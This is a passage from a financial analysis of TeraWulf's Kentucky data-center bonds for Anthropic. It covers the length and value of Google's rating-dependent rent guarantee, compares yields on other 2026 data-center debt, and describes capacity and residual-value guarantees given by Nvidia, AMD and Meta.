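The length of the guarantee depends on when Anthropic gets its rating. The table below assumes that TeraWulf delivers three equal buildings, one each at the end of December 2027, March 2028 and June 2028, and that each earns a third of the average rent.

| Anthropic gets a strong rating | Guarantee ends | Time in force, first building | Time in force, last building | Rent falling due under the guarantee |
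|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2027 | End of March 2028 | 3 months | None | about $80 million |
| End of June 2028 | End of September 2028 | 9 months | 3 months | about $475 million |
| End of September 2028 | End of December 2028 | 12 months | 6 months | about $710 million |
| End of December 2029 | End of March 2030 | 27 months | 21 months | about $1.9 billion |
| Not before the bonds mature | After December 2031 | At least 48 months | At least 42 months | about $3.6 billion by December 2031 |

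TeraWulf expects the guarantee to end in 2028, and the third row uses the latest date that fits. In that case, less than 4% of the $19 billion would fall due while Google was liable. If Anthropic got its rating early in 2027, Google's guarantee might never take effect.

Construction delays would shorten the guarantee further, because its end depends on Anthropic's rating, regardless of when the buildings open. If the last building opened at the end of 2028 and Anthropic had already met the rating condition, lenders would never have a guarantee for a third of the campus.

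The last column shows only the rent due while the guarantee is in force, and Google could owe much more. If Anthropic defaulted a week before the guarantee ended, Google would presumably have to take over the leases for years or pay the termination fees.

### What lenders gain from a short guarantee

Google's guarantee will be short only if Anthropic becomes financially strong enough by 2028 for lenders to rely on it alone. Otherwise, Google remains responsible for the rent, possibly until after the bonds have matured. This protects investors who buy the bonds in December 2026 against the risk that Anthropic doesn't become that strong.

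Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would fail to get a strong rating and then default after the buildings opened, and that lenders would then lose half their money without Google's guarantee. Their expected loss would be 5% of $5.25 billion, or about $260 million, the same amount they would earn by charging one extra percentage point of interest for five years. A guarantee that removed this risk could therefore be worth about a percentage point of interest on the bonds, even if it most likely lasted less than a year.

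Lenders also gain some protection while a new campus has little track record. In 2028, Anthropic will have paid rent at Hawesville for a few months at most, and Raylan Data will have spent nearly all the borrowed money. If Anthropic decided it wanted fewer data centers, the landlord would have to find a tenant for 401 MW at once.

Other lenders apparently want similar support for Anthropic's obligations. Nscale, a neocloud planning a data center for Anthropic, has been looking for a large guarantor, and Nvidia may take that role, according to ServerNews.

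Nothing TeraWulf or Google has announced suggests that the guarantee would return if Anthropic gained a strong credit rating and later lost it. If Anthropic met the rating condition in 2028 and AI companies got into trouble in 2030, bondholders would be depending on a weakened Anthropic about a year before they were due to be repaid.

Lake Mariner's bondholders are better protected because Google's guarantee there lasts longer than their notes. At Hawesville, the guarantee will probably end before the bonds mature, so bondholders are also betting that a strong rating in 2028 will be a good predictor of Anthropic's condition in 2031.

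### If Anthropic fails during construction

Until late 2027, Google's support protects lenders even less. If Anthropic became insolvent before then, it would probably never take delivery of the last data hall, so the guarantee would not start. Bondholders would have a claim on unfinished buildings designed for one tenant, without the pledge of warrants that Google gave lenders at Lake Mariner.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes such an early failure unlikely. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, about 85 times the average yearly rent at Hawesville. It has many other uses for the money, including other data centers, but during the bonds' first year that cash probably protects lenders against Anthropic's failure more than Google's promise does.

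Construction trouble is a more likely problem, and neither Google nor Anthropic has taken on that risk. TeraWulf may have to pay for overruns while it is also building Muskie, a 1-gigawatt campus elsewhere in Kentucky. According to Moadel, the $4–4.5 billion of development costs leave TeraWulf and its lenders exposed until Anthropic's campus is ready.

### Anthropic's prospects for a strong rating

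Anthropic does not yet have an investment-grade rating, but TeraWulf's bond sale is "structured around expectations" that Anthropic will get one in the near term, according to The News International, citing the Financial Times.

Blackstone's doubt about a rating immediately after the listing fits that plan, because TeraWulf does not need Anthropic to have a strong rating until about September 2028, nearly two years later. But rating agencies will look beyond the cash Anthropic raised. They are likely to ask whether its income can cover 20 years of rent at several sites, and its chip purchases, if competition pushes down the price of AI.

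The listing does make Anthropic easier for bondholders to assess as a tenant, because it will have to publish its accounts every quarter. Bondholders have much less information about Fluidstack, which is still private.

A late rating would be worse for Google than for the bondholders, because Google would remain liable for longer and the bondholders would keep its support. TeraWulf, however, might lose a chance to replace the bonds with cheaper investment-grade debt, which it could hope to do with finished buildings and a highly rated tenant. Without the rating, it would have to ask new lenders to rely on Google for longer.

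### Google's fee

Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the guarantee, and Google takes no TeraWulf shares in return. The companies have not disclosed the fee. Google could still become a part owner of Raylan Data if it paid a termination fee, which gives it some protection if Anthropic fails.

A yearly fee suits a guarantee of uncertain length better than warrants do, because the fee would end when the guarantee did. If TeraWulf had paid in advance with warrants, as it did at Lake Mariner, Google would have kept them even if Anthropic got its rating before the last building opened. Google may have asked for a fixed sum instead, in which case an early rating would save Anthropic and TeraWulf nothing.

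TeraWulf's low share price was another reason to avoid warrants. At $11.70 a share, warrants worth $500 million would have covered about 43 million shares, nearly 9% of those outstanding in June.

Each percentage point of interest on the bonds costs about $53 million a year. If Google's support reduced the rate by two points, TeraWulf and Anthropic could together pay up to about $105 million a year for it and still save money. Anthropic has a reason to contribute because TeraWulf would probably have charged a higher rent, or been unable to build the campus, if lenders had refused reasonable terms.

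### The fall in TeraWulf's stock

TeraWulf's stock closed 6.6% lower on November 4. At midday, when Moadel compared it with other former bitcoin miners, TeraWulf was down about 4%, while Cipher was down 18% and IREN 9%. Google's support may have limited TeraWulf's fall.

The comparison is weak evidence for that. Texas's governor-elect had pledged a moratorium on data centers, which threatened Cipher and IREN far more than TeraWulf because their development pipelines are entirely in Texas. TeraWulf's main campuses are in New York and Kentucky, and it had already agreed to sell its stake in Abernathy. All these stocks had also risen the day before, so part of the fall was a reversal of those gains.

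Investors may have learned little from the November announcement. TeraWulf had told them in July to expect investment-grade backing, and the announcement confirmed that the backing would not start for at least a year. The stock fell about 4% more in overnight trading after the Financial Times reported the planned bond sale in December. By then, shareholders had reason to worry about the bonds' interest rate, because they receive only what remains of Anthropic's rent after bondholders are paid.

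### The $5.25 billion bond sale

TeraWulf launched the bond sale on December 7, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note that lists Bloomberg among its sources. The note describes five-year bonds totaling about $5.25 billion, slightly more than the $5 billion in earlier reports. TeraWulf is selling them as high yield, so it does not expect Google's guarantee to lift them to investment grade. On December 8, Ad Valorem still listed the final interest rate as something to watch for, and the bonds' credit ratings were not public.

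Investors were much less receptive than when TeraWulf's subsidiary sold the Lake Mariner notes. Ad Valorem describes the December sales as ending a two-month drought in junk bonds for AI projects. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027–2030 by about 40%, to $754.8 billion. Anthropic's rent does not depend on a neocloud, but weaker spending by neoclouds would make it harder to find another tenant for Hawesville.

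The yield on TeraWulf's first project bond gives a rough idea of the likely cost. Fleury, the company's finance chief, put it at about 7%. Fleury presumably meant the current market yield on the Lake Mariner notes, because their interest rate is 7.75%. If so, investors were paying about $102–103 per $100 of face value, and the notes had held up well despite the fall in AI stocks.

The higher yield comes from Applied Digital, another developer, which priced $1.49 billion of five-year notes the same week for a building leased to a Meta subsidiary. The notes pay 8.5% interest and sold at 95.6% of face value, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (2026), so they yield about 9.6%.

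Most of the construction at Hawesville is still ahead, as it is at Applied Digital's project, whereas Lake Mariner has one finished Fluidstack building and another partly running. TeraWulf may therefore struggle to match the 7% yield that Fleury mentioned. The table compares the results if the new bonds paid interest at either of the two yields or at 8%. It assumes that TeraWulf keeps 85% of the average rent after operating costs, or about $808 million a year, the same share it expected to keep at the first Lake Mariner buildings.

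| Interest rate | Yearly interest on $5.25 billion | Rent after costs, as a multiple of interest |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | about $368 million | 2.2 |
| 8% | $420 million | 1.9 |
| 9.6% | $504 million | 1.6 |

Anthropic's rent would cover the interest at any of these rates, but it could not repay the bonds in five years. At 8%, even if Raylan Data used all its spare rent to repay principal from July 2028, it would still owe about $3.7 billion in December 2031. The remaining leases would bring in about $13 billion after operating costs, so new lenders should be willing to replace that debt if they trust Anthropic to pay for another 16 years. If Anthropic has met the rating condition by then, those lenders will not have Google's guarantee.

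## Comparable data-center debt without a Google guarantee

The price of TeraWulf's Kentucky bonds will show what investors charge with Google's support. The best evidence of what they would charge without it is the pricing of debt that other companies sold for similar projects, mostly in 2026.

### Volta's loan for Anthropic's capacity in Norway

Volta Infrastructure Holdings is a neocloud that two former Brookfield executives founded in early 2026. In October it borrowed $5 billion for a data center at Tydal, Norway, where Anthropic has agreed to buy about $10 billion of computing capacity. Volta leases the 121 MW campus from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer for 16 years, but Anthropic's contract lasts only six, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026). For the last ten years of its lease, Volta will need Anthropic to renew or another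 customer to replace it.

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs first offered Volta's $5 billion loan to investors at 6.25–6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate and a price of 97–98 cents on the dollar. They sold it on October 15 at 6.5 points above the benchmark and 95 cents on the dollar, for a yield above 11%, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026). Volta therefore received $4.75 billion before fees but owes $5 billion. The additional last-minute discount cost it $100–150 million, and it also agreed to pay a penalty if it repays early.

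The loan had no credit rating, which made it harder to sell to collateralized loan obligations, the funds that buy most loans of this kind. The interest rate will change if Volta obtains certain ratings, and presumably a good one would lower it. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) cited the rating provision and the high interest rate as signs of lenders' nervousness. The provision depends on Volta's own rating, whereas Google's guarantee in Kentucky ends when Anthropic's rating is strong enough.

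Reports of the loan name no hyperscaler as a guarantor, and the outside support they mention comes from a bank. According to Park's *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*, JPMorgan was to provide a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays if its customer doesn't and then tries to recover the money from the customer. Volta is borrowing the same amount to make lease payments to Bitdeer, so the letter probably protects Bitdeer rather than Volta's lenders. The letter depended on funding conditions, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*.

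Volta's yield is almost five percentage points higher than the 6.25% on the Google-backed notes for Sullivan County, Indiana, but most of that gap probably has other causes. Volta will spend the other $3.7 billion of its loan on about 36,000 Nvidia chips, which lose value much faster than a building. Its debt is about $41 million per megawatt, compared with $13.3 million in Indiana. Volta was also a new company, and it borrowed in a week when yields on CoreWeave's junk bonds passed 15%.

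### Buildings leased to hyperscalers

In June 2026, Cipher offered $810 million of junk bonds at a yield of about 6.25% to finish Stingray, its 100 MW data center for Amazon in West Texas. It was Cipher's third junk-bond sale in four months, according to Stanciuc. The yield was the same as on the Google-backed Indiana notes two months earlier.

Applied Digital paid much more in December. Its $1.49 billion of five-year notes, for a building leased to a Meta subsidiary, yield about 9.6%, and interest will cost about $127 million a year. Because the tenant is a subsidiary, lenders would also want to know whether Meta has promised to pay the rent.

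Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of investment-grade notes for Beacon Point, a 352 MW project in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8 (2026) describes the tenant only as a company rated AA− or higher, and Milbank (2026) calls it a hyperscaler. The lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

CleanSpark, another bitcoin miner, priced $2.276 billion of secured notes for its site at Sandersville, Georgia, on September 18, 2026, according to NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026). An unnamed technology company with a high investment-grade rating has leased 175 MW there for 20 years, for $6.6 billion, with the first delivery due in the fourth quarter of 2027. It signed directly with CleanSpark, according to Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*,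 so there was no tenant with weak credit that needed a guarantee. The tenant also obtained exclusivity over CleanSpark's 885 MW of sites in Texas, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026).

### Yields with and without Google

The table adds three other 2026 bond sales. Yields are interest rates, adjusted for any known discount from face value. A dash marks a detail missing from the comparison.

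| Date | Developer or borrower, and site | Amount | Due | Rating | Tenant or customer | Support for the rent | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion | 2030 | Ba2/BB | Mainly Fluidstack | Google, in part | 7.75% |
| November 2025 | Cipher, Barber Lake | $1.73 billion | 2030 | BB- | Fluidstack | Google, in part | 7.125% |
| December 2025 | TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy | $1.29 billion | 2030 | High yield | Fluidstack | Google, in part | 7.25% |
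| April 2026 | Fluidstack and Next Frontier, Sullivan County | $5.7 billion | 2031 | High yield | Probably Fluidstack | Google | 6.25% |
| April 2026 | Hut 8, River Bend | $3.25 billion | 2042 | BBB- | Fluidstack | Google, all rent | 6.192% |
| April 2026 | Core Scientific | $3.3 billion | 2031 | — | Probably CoreWeave | No hyperscaler named | about 7.9% |
| April 2026 | Fleet Data Centers, Nevada | $4.6 billion | 2031 | — | Unnamed | — | 6.5% |
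| Early to mid-2026 | Applied Digital, North Dakota | $1.59 billion | — | High yield | CoreWeave | No hyperscaler named | 7% |
| June 2026 | Cipher, Stingray | $810 million | — | High yield | Amazon | Amazon's own lease | about 6.25% |
| June 2026 | Hut 8, Beacon Point | $4.25 billion | 2042 | Baa2 | Unnamed hyperscaler | Tenant's own lease | 6.129% |
| September 2026 | CleanSpark, Sandersville | $2.276 billion | — | — | Unnamed technology company | Tenant's own lease | — |
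| October 2026 | Volta, Tydal | $5.0 billion | — | Unrated | Anthropic | Bank letter of credit | above 11% |
| December 2026 | Applied Digital, site for Meta | $1.49 billion | 2031 | — | Meta subsidiary | — | about 9.6% |
| December 2026 | TeraWulf, Hawesville | $5.25 billion | 2031 | High yield | Anthropic | Google, until Anthropic has a strong rating | Not yet priced |

### Why a simple difference in yields misleads

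The date of a debt sale can affect the interest rate more than the tenant does. Applied Digital paid 7% to finance a fourth building for CoreWeave at its North Dakota campus, down from 10% six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*. That three-point drop, for the same campus and tenant, is larger than most of the gaps in the table. By December, Applied Digital was paying 9.6% on a building for Meta's subsidiary, though Meta is a much stronger company than CoreWeave.

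Loans secured by chips also became more expensive in the second half of 2026. In March, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against contracts with Meta, partly at a floating rate 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). In late November, it was offering 3.25 points above the benchmark on another loan tied to a Meta contract, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026).

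The 7% yield that Fleury gave, probably for the Lake Mariner notes, is 2.6 percentage points below the yield on Applied Digital's new notes. Google's partial guarantee of Fluidstack seems unlikely to be worth that much more than a lease to Meta's subsidiary. Part of the gap is probably because construction is further along at Lake Mariner. Investors may also demand a higher yield on a large new bond than on one already trading.

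Lease length also affects yields. Hut 8's notes mature in 2042 but pay less than most of the five-year notes, partly because rent from its 15-year leases can repay them in full. At River Bend, principal repayments start in May 2028, according to Proximo's *Hut 8 prices $3.25bn US data centre notes* (2026).

Debt per megawatt also varies widely. Cipher's new notes for Stingray come to $8.1 million per megawatt and CleanSpark's to $13.0 million. Fleet Data Centers (2026) borrowed $23 million per megawatt for a Nevada facility with 200 MW of critical IT load. Fleet's lenders would need a very reliable tenant or very high rent to be as safe as Cipher's.

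### Hut 8's two bonds

River Bend and Beacon Point are the most similar pair in the table. The same developer borrowed for both within six weeks, before either was finished. Each has a 15-year lease, and the rent should fully repay the notes. The projects differ mainly in whose credit backs the rent.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| Sale closed | April 30, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Who owes the rent | Fluidstack, guaranteed by Google | Unnamed hyperscaler |
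| Rent over 15 years | $7.0 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Debt per megawatt | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
| Debt as a share of total rent | 46% | 43% |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Margin over US Treasury bonds | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |

The interest rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points, but Treasury yields rose by about 0.14 points between the two sales. Investors therefore charged 0.20 points more over Treasuries for River Bend, or about $6.5 million a year on the full $3.25 billion. So with Google guaranteeing all the rent, a project leased to Fluidstack could borrow almost as cheaply as one leased to a hyperscaler.

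Even that small gap may have other causes. Beacon Point has less debt relative to its rent, and by June investors had already seen the structure once. Moody's also rated Beacon Point one step higher than S&P and Fitch rated River Bend, and agencies can disagree about the same bond. S&P had a positive outlook on River Bend, according to Hut 8 (2026), meaning it might raise the rating.

Google may be on both sides of the comparison. The Tech Capital's *Hut 8 signs second fifteen year lease at 1GW Beacon Point campus* suggests that the secrecy about the tenant points to a company such as Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. If the tenant is Google, the 0.20-point difference would measure how much more investors trust Google as a tenant than as a guarantor.

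Comparing the pair can't establish what River Bend would have paid with Fluidstack alone. The comparison is also weak evidence about Lake Mariner and Barber Lake, where Google's guarantee is only partial.

### What the guarantee may be worth

Estimating the guarantee's value requires comparing the Google-backed notes with similar notes that have a weaker tenant and no guarantor. Core Scientific's notes are probably the best available match. They pay 7.75% and sold at 99.25% of face value, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026), for a yield of about 7.9%. The Indiana project sold Google-backed notes in the same month, also due in 2031, at 6.25%, or about 1.7 percentage points less.

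Core Scientific has leased to CoreWeave since 2024, so CoreWeave's rent probably supports most of this debt. CoreWeave was larger and better known than Fluidstack, and some of Core Scientific's buildings may already have been earning rent. Investors would probably have charged Fluidstack more than 7.9% for an unfinished project without Google's guarantee, so 1.7 points looks low.

Two CoreWeave loans allow a comparison within one company. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the company's $8.5 billion loan against Meta's contracts was investment grade. Around May, CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers rated below investment grade, paying 4.50 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 2.25 on the Meta-backed loan. Moody's and Fitch rated the $3.1 billion loan junk, according to The Energy Mag's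 *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. The loans had similar terms, about six years for the Meta-backed loan and five and a half for the other.

That 2.25-point gap is for loans that finance chips rather than buildings, and the loans also differ in who must repay them. Lenders on the Meta loan generally can't pursue CoreWeave itself for repayment, while CoreWeave guarantees its newer loans (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*). CoreWeave pays 9–11% on the newer loans, compared with 7% on the Meta loan. Lenders evidently considered CoreWeave's own guarantee a poor substitute for Meta's contracts.

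| Debt with weaker backing | Debt with stronger backing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital for CoreWeave, six months before its 7% sale: 10% | Google-backed notes, October–December 2025: 7.125–7.75% | 2.3–2.9 points |
| Core Scientific, April 2026: 7.9% | Google-backed Indiana notes, April 2026: 6.25% | 1.7 points |
| Applied Digital for CoreWeave, early to mid-2026: 7% | Google-backed Indiana notes, April 2026: 6.25% | 0.75 points |
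| CoreWeave loan on weaker customers, about May 2026: benchmark plus 4.50 | CoreWeave loan on Meta contracts, March 2026: benchmark plus 2.25 | 2.25 points |
| Volta loan, October 2026: benchmark plus 6.5 | CoreWeave loan on a Meta contract, November 2026: benchmark plus 3.25 | 3.25 points |

The first row is based on the assumption that Applied Digital's 10% sale took place in late 2025. That date fits The Next Web's comparison with a December peak in the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt. The figure in the last row is probably too high as an estimate for Google, because Volta, unlike CoreWeave, was a new borrower.

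Google's guarantee saves a developer an estimated one to three percentage points of interest, and perhaps two in ordinary conditions. The saving seems to be smaller when lenders are eager and larger when they are nervous. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* puts the data-center debt with Google's conditional support at about $15.2 billion, which matches the total for the first five projects in the main table. Saving two points on that debt would be worth about $300 million a year.

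For Lake Mariner, the gap in late 2025 is the most relevant. If TeraWulf's subsidiary had borrowed at 10% without Google's guarantee, it would pay $72 million a year more in interest than it does at 7.75%, or $360 million more over five years. That is less than the roughly $515 million of warrants that TeraWulf gave Google. We can't tell from yields whether the guarantee was worth the warrants, because none of the bonds in the table depended on Fluidstack's rent alone.

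If the Kentucky bonds have a fixed rate, TeraWulf will keep any interest saving from Google's guarantee until it repays or replaces the bonds, even after the guarantee ends. But investors know that the guarantee may be short, so it could well lower the rate by less than at Lake Mariner.

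## Guarantees given by other technology companies

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has guaranteed far more than Google. As of late October 2026, it could have to pay up to $118 billion under its guarantees, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Alphabet reported $48.0 billion of signed guarantees a few weeks earlier. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

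Some of these guarantees cover a tenant's rent, as Google's do. In others, the guarantor agrees to buy unsold computing capacity, or to make up the difference if a building loses value.

### Promises to buy unsold capacity

In September 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave signed a $6.3 billion order with Nvidia, which supplies its chips and owns shares in it. Until April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any data-center capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to the SEC filing quoted in RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity*. Nvidia owes nothing unless CoreWeave has the capacity available and delivers it.

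Suppose a neocloud could earn $1 billion a year by renting out all its computers, and needs $700 million to pay its lenders, landlord and electricity bills. If customers take only 60% of the capacity, it earns $600 million and is $100 million short. If a chip maker has to buy the other 40% at the same price, the neocloud earns the full $1 billion and can pay everyone. If demand recovers and customers take 90%, the chip maker pays for only 10%.

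Nvidia's order should help CoreWeave through a period of weak demand, and CoreWeave's stock rose 8% on the news, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order* (2025). But $6.3 billion over about six and a half years is modest for a company that borrowed $8.5 billion in a single loan in March 2026.

CoreWeave's lenders could also lose Nvidia's order if CoreWeave failed, when they would most need another source of income. Either company can end the agreement if the other enters insolvency proceedings that are not resolved within 90 days, according to Converge Digest. At Lake Mariner, by contrast, Fluidstack's insolvency is one of the events that require Google to act.

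Nvidia has since made similar promises on a larger scale. Nvidia (2026), its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, lists $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements". Under these agreements, neoclouds buy Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia agrees to rent computing capacity from them. About $27 billion is due in the four fiscal years from February 2027, and the rest later. Nvidia doesn't name the neoclouds in the note describing the agreements, so the total may include CoreWeave's order.

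A neocloud can stop supplying capacity to Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. The neocloud thus has a buyer if the market is weak, while keeping most of the benefit of a strong market. In return, Nvidia sells more chips and, under certain conditions, receives a share of what the other customers pay.

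AMD, a rival chip maker, reportedly made a similar promise about its own chips. The neocloud Crusoe was borrowing $300 million from Goldman Sachs to buy and install AMD's chips, which would also serve as collateral. AMD offered to lease the chips back if Crusoe could not find customers for them, according to Reuters' *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports* (2026). The account comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal.

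Reuters reports that AMD's support got Crusoe an interest rate of about 6%, much lower than it could have got otherwise. A few months later, CoreWeave was paying 9–11% on chip loans that depended on customers with weaker credit. AMD's promise may therefore have cut Crusoe's rate by several percentage points, saving it perhaps $10 million a year. If AMD had to honor the promise, it would be paying for chips it had already sold, but it could use them.

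### Nvidia's guarantees of neoclouds' rent

Nvidia has guaranteed some neoclouds' data-center leases, the closest equivalent to Google's arrangement with Fluidstack. If one of these neoclouds defaults, Nvidia pays the landlord. Nvidia put its maximum exposure at $3.5 billion in July 2026, an amount that falls over five to seven years as the neoclouds pay their rent.

The neoclouds have placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds it in case Nvidia has to pay. This is about 20% of the maximum Nvidia could have to pay. It reduces Nvidia's potential loss without reducing what the landlords can claim.

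These guarantees appear to have grown quickly. Nvidia's total rose by $9.5 billion between July and October, while the part tied to OpenAI's campus in Ohio stayed at $105 billion, so guarantees for other partners must have risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

Nvidia has gone further at some sites by signing the leases itself. These leases commit it to about $20 billion over terms of roughly 15 years, starting between early 2027 and early 2029. Nvidia expects to reassign the leases to other companies, but it will owe the rent if it can't find any.

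The commitments in Nvidia's July accounts that support other companies' data centers, including the one in Ohio, total $164.5 billion. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published in October, gives a similar total. Nvidia would receive computing capacity for some of this money and might never have to pay the rest.

The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was also discussing guarantees with Nscale, the neocloud seeking a guarantor for its Anthropic project. The guarantees would cover billions of dollars of debt to build a 460 MW data center. The companies had not signed a deal, and the terms could still change.

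A guarantee of Nscale's debt could protect lenders more fully than a guarantee of Anthropic's payments. If Nscale finished the data center late and could not pay its lenders, Nvidia might have to pay them even if Anthropic had met its obligations. That would depend largely on when the guarantee started. Nscale has good reason to want an agreement soon, because Anthropic can withdraw if the project's funding misses a deadline, according to *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026).

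### How a residual value guarantee works

A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount when its user gives it up. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. If the car is worth less than the guaranteed amount when the driver returns it, the guarantor pays the difference.

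For a data center, suppose a landlord spends $1 billion on a building, of which it has borrowed $800 million. A tenant leases the building for four years at $100 million a year, with options to extend. The tenant also guarantees that the building will be worth at least $850 million if it leaves after four years, but limits its payment to $300 million. If it does leave, the guarantee works as follows:

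1. The tenant decides not to extend the lease, and its rent payments stop.
2. The landlord sells the building or has it valued.
3. The landlord subtracts the building's value from the guaranteed $850 million. If the result is negative, the tenant owes nothing.
4. Otherwise, the tenant pays the shortfall, up to $300 million.
5. The landlord uses the payment and the proceeds of any sale to repay its lenders.

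In millions of dollars, the tenant pays min(300, max(0, 850 − *V*)), where *V* is the building's value. The table assumes that the landlord still owes its lenders $750 million when it sells the building.

| Sale price | Shortfall | Tenant pays | Result for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | None | Nothing | Repaid in full, with $150 million left for the landlord |
| $600 million | $250 million | $250 million | Repaid in full, with $100 million left for the landlord |
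| $450 million | $400 million | $300 million | Repaid in full, with nothing left |
| $300 million | $550 million | $300 million | Lose $150 million |

The cap matters only if the building is worth less than $550 million, which is 45% below its original cost. In a real contract, the guaranteed value would usually fall over time as the building aged and the landlord repaid its debt.

If the tenant had instead signed a 16-year lease and left after four years, it would have owed up to $1.2 billion in rent, less whatever the landlord could earn from a new tenant. With the guarantee, it owes at most $300 million and may owe nothing. The lenders are still well protected, but the landlord gives up 12 more years of certain income.

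### Meta's guarantee at Hyperion

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, its data-center campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to own the campus. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they will share about $27 billion in development costs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of $3 billion from the venture, according to Verdict. Part of Blue Owl's money comes from bonds sold to PIMCO and other investors.

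Meta will lease the entire campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Leases to hyperscalers usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Without a further commitment, the bondholders would have risked Meta leaving long before its rent had covered the debt.

Meta guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or chooses not to extend it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the venture an amount based on the campus's value at that time. Meta describes the payment as capped, but its announcement does not give the cap. The bondholders' protection depends heavily on the cap, because few companies could use a campus of this size if Meta no longer wanted it.

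Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor, so if it became insolvent, the lease and the guarantee would probably both fail. The guarantee gives investors a longer commitment from a company whose credit is already strong. Fluidstack has long leases but weak credit, so Google's guarantees of its rent provide stronger credit rather than a longer commitment.

The Hyperion guarantee can also come into effect if Meta decides that it needs fewer data centers, or newer ones elsewhere, even if nothing has gone wrong at the company. Meta says the short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility", and it provides the guarantee in exchange for that flexibility.

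### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The largest guarantee by far is Nvidia's, for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, is developing the campus and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts of critical IT load and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

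Nvidia's guarantee is about $25 million per megawatt, roughly three times the per-megawatt amount of Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner, partly because Nvidia's also covers costs for electricity supply and transmission lines.

Press reports in July had put Nvidia's guarantee at $250 billion. Nvidia has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts, the second half of the campus, which would add about $93 billion to the guarantee at the same rate. If the July figure covered the whole campus, most of the reduction came from postponing the second half.

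#### When the guarantee starts

SB Energy will build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally starts when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready between February 2028 and January 2029. If the phases are equal, each will add about $11.7 billion to the amount Nvidia has at risk. That amount then declines over the phase's 20-year lease.

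Under the form of contract that Nvidia filed in August 2026, Nvidia owes nothing for lost value until the building meets the lease's conditions for being ready to use, even if OpenAI has defaulted. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and purchases of computing equipment were under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) presents this as new, but the form filed in August was already stricter in most respects.

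SB Energy and its lenders therefore carry most of the construction risk, as TeraWulf and its lenders do in Kentucky. A possible exception is the "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" defined in the form (RFS presumably stands for "ready for service"), which suggests that someone may owe money if a project ends early. Nvidia removed the amount from the published version.

#### If OpenAI defaults

The guarantee can be triggered only if the tenant, OpenAI's subsidiary, becomes insolvent or fails to pay certain lease costs after any grace period. The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. The landlord then notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to verify the default and choose what to do next.

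The form gives Nvidia five options:

- It can take over the lease, or have another company do so.
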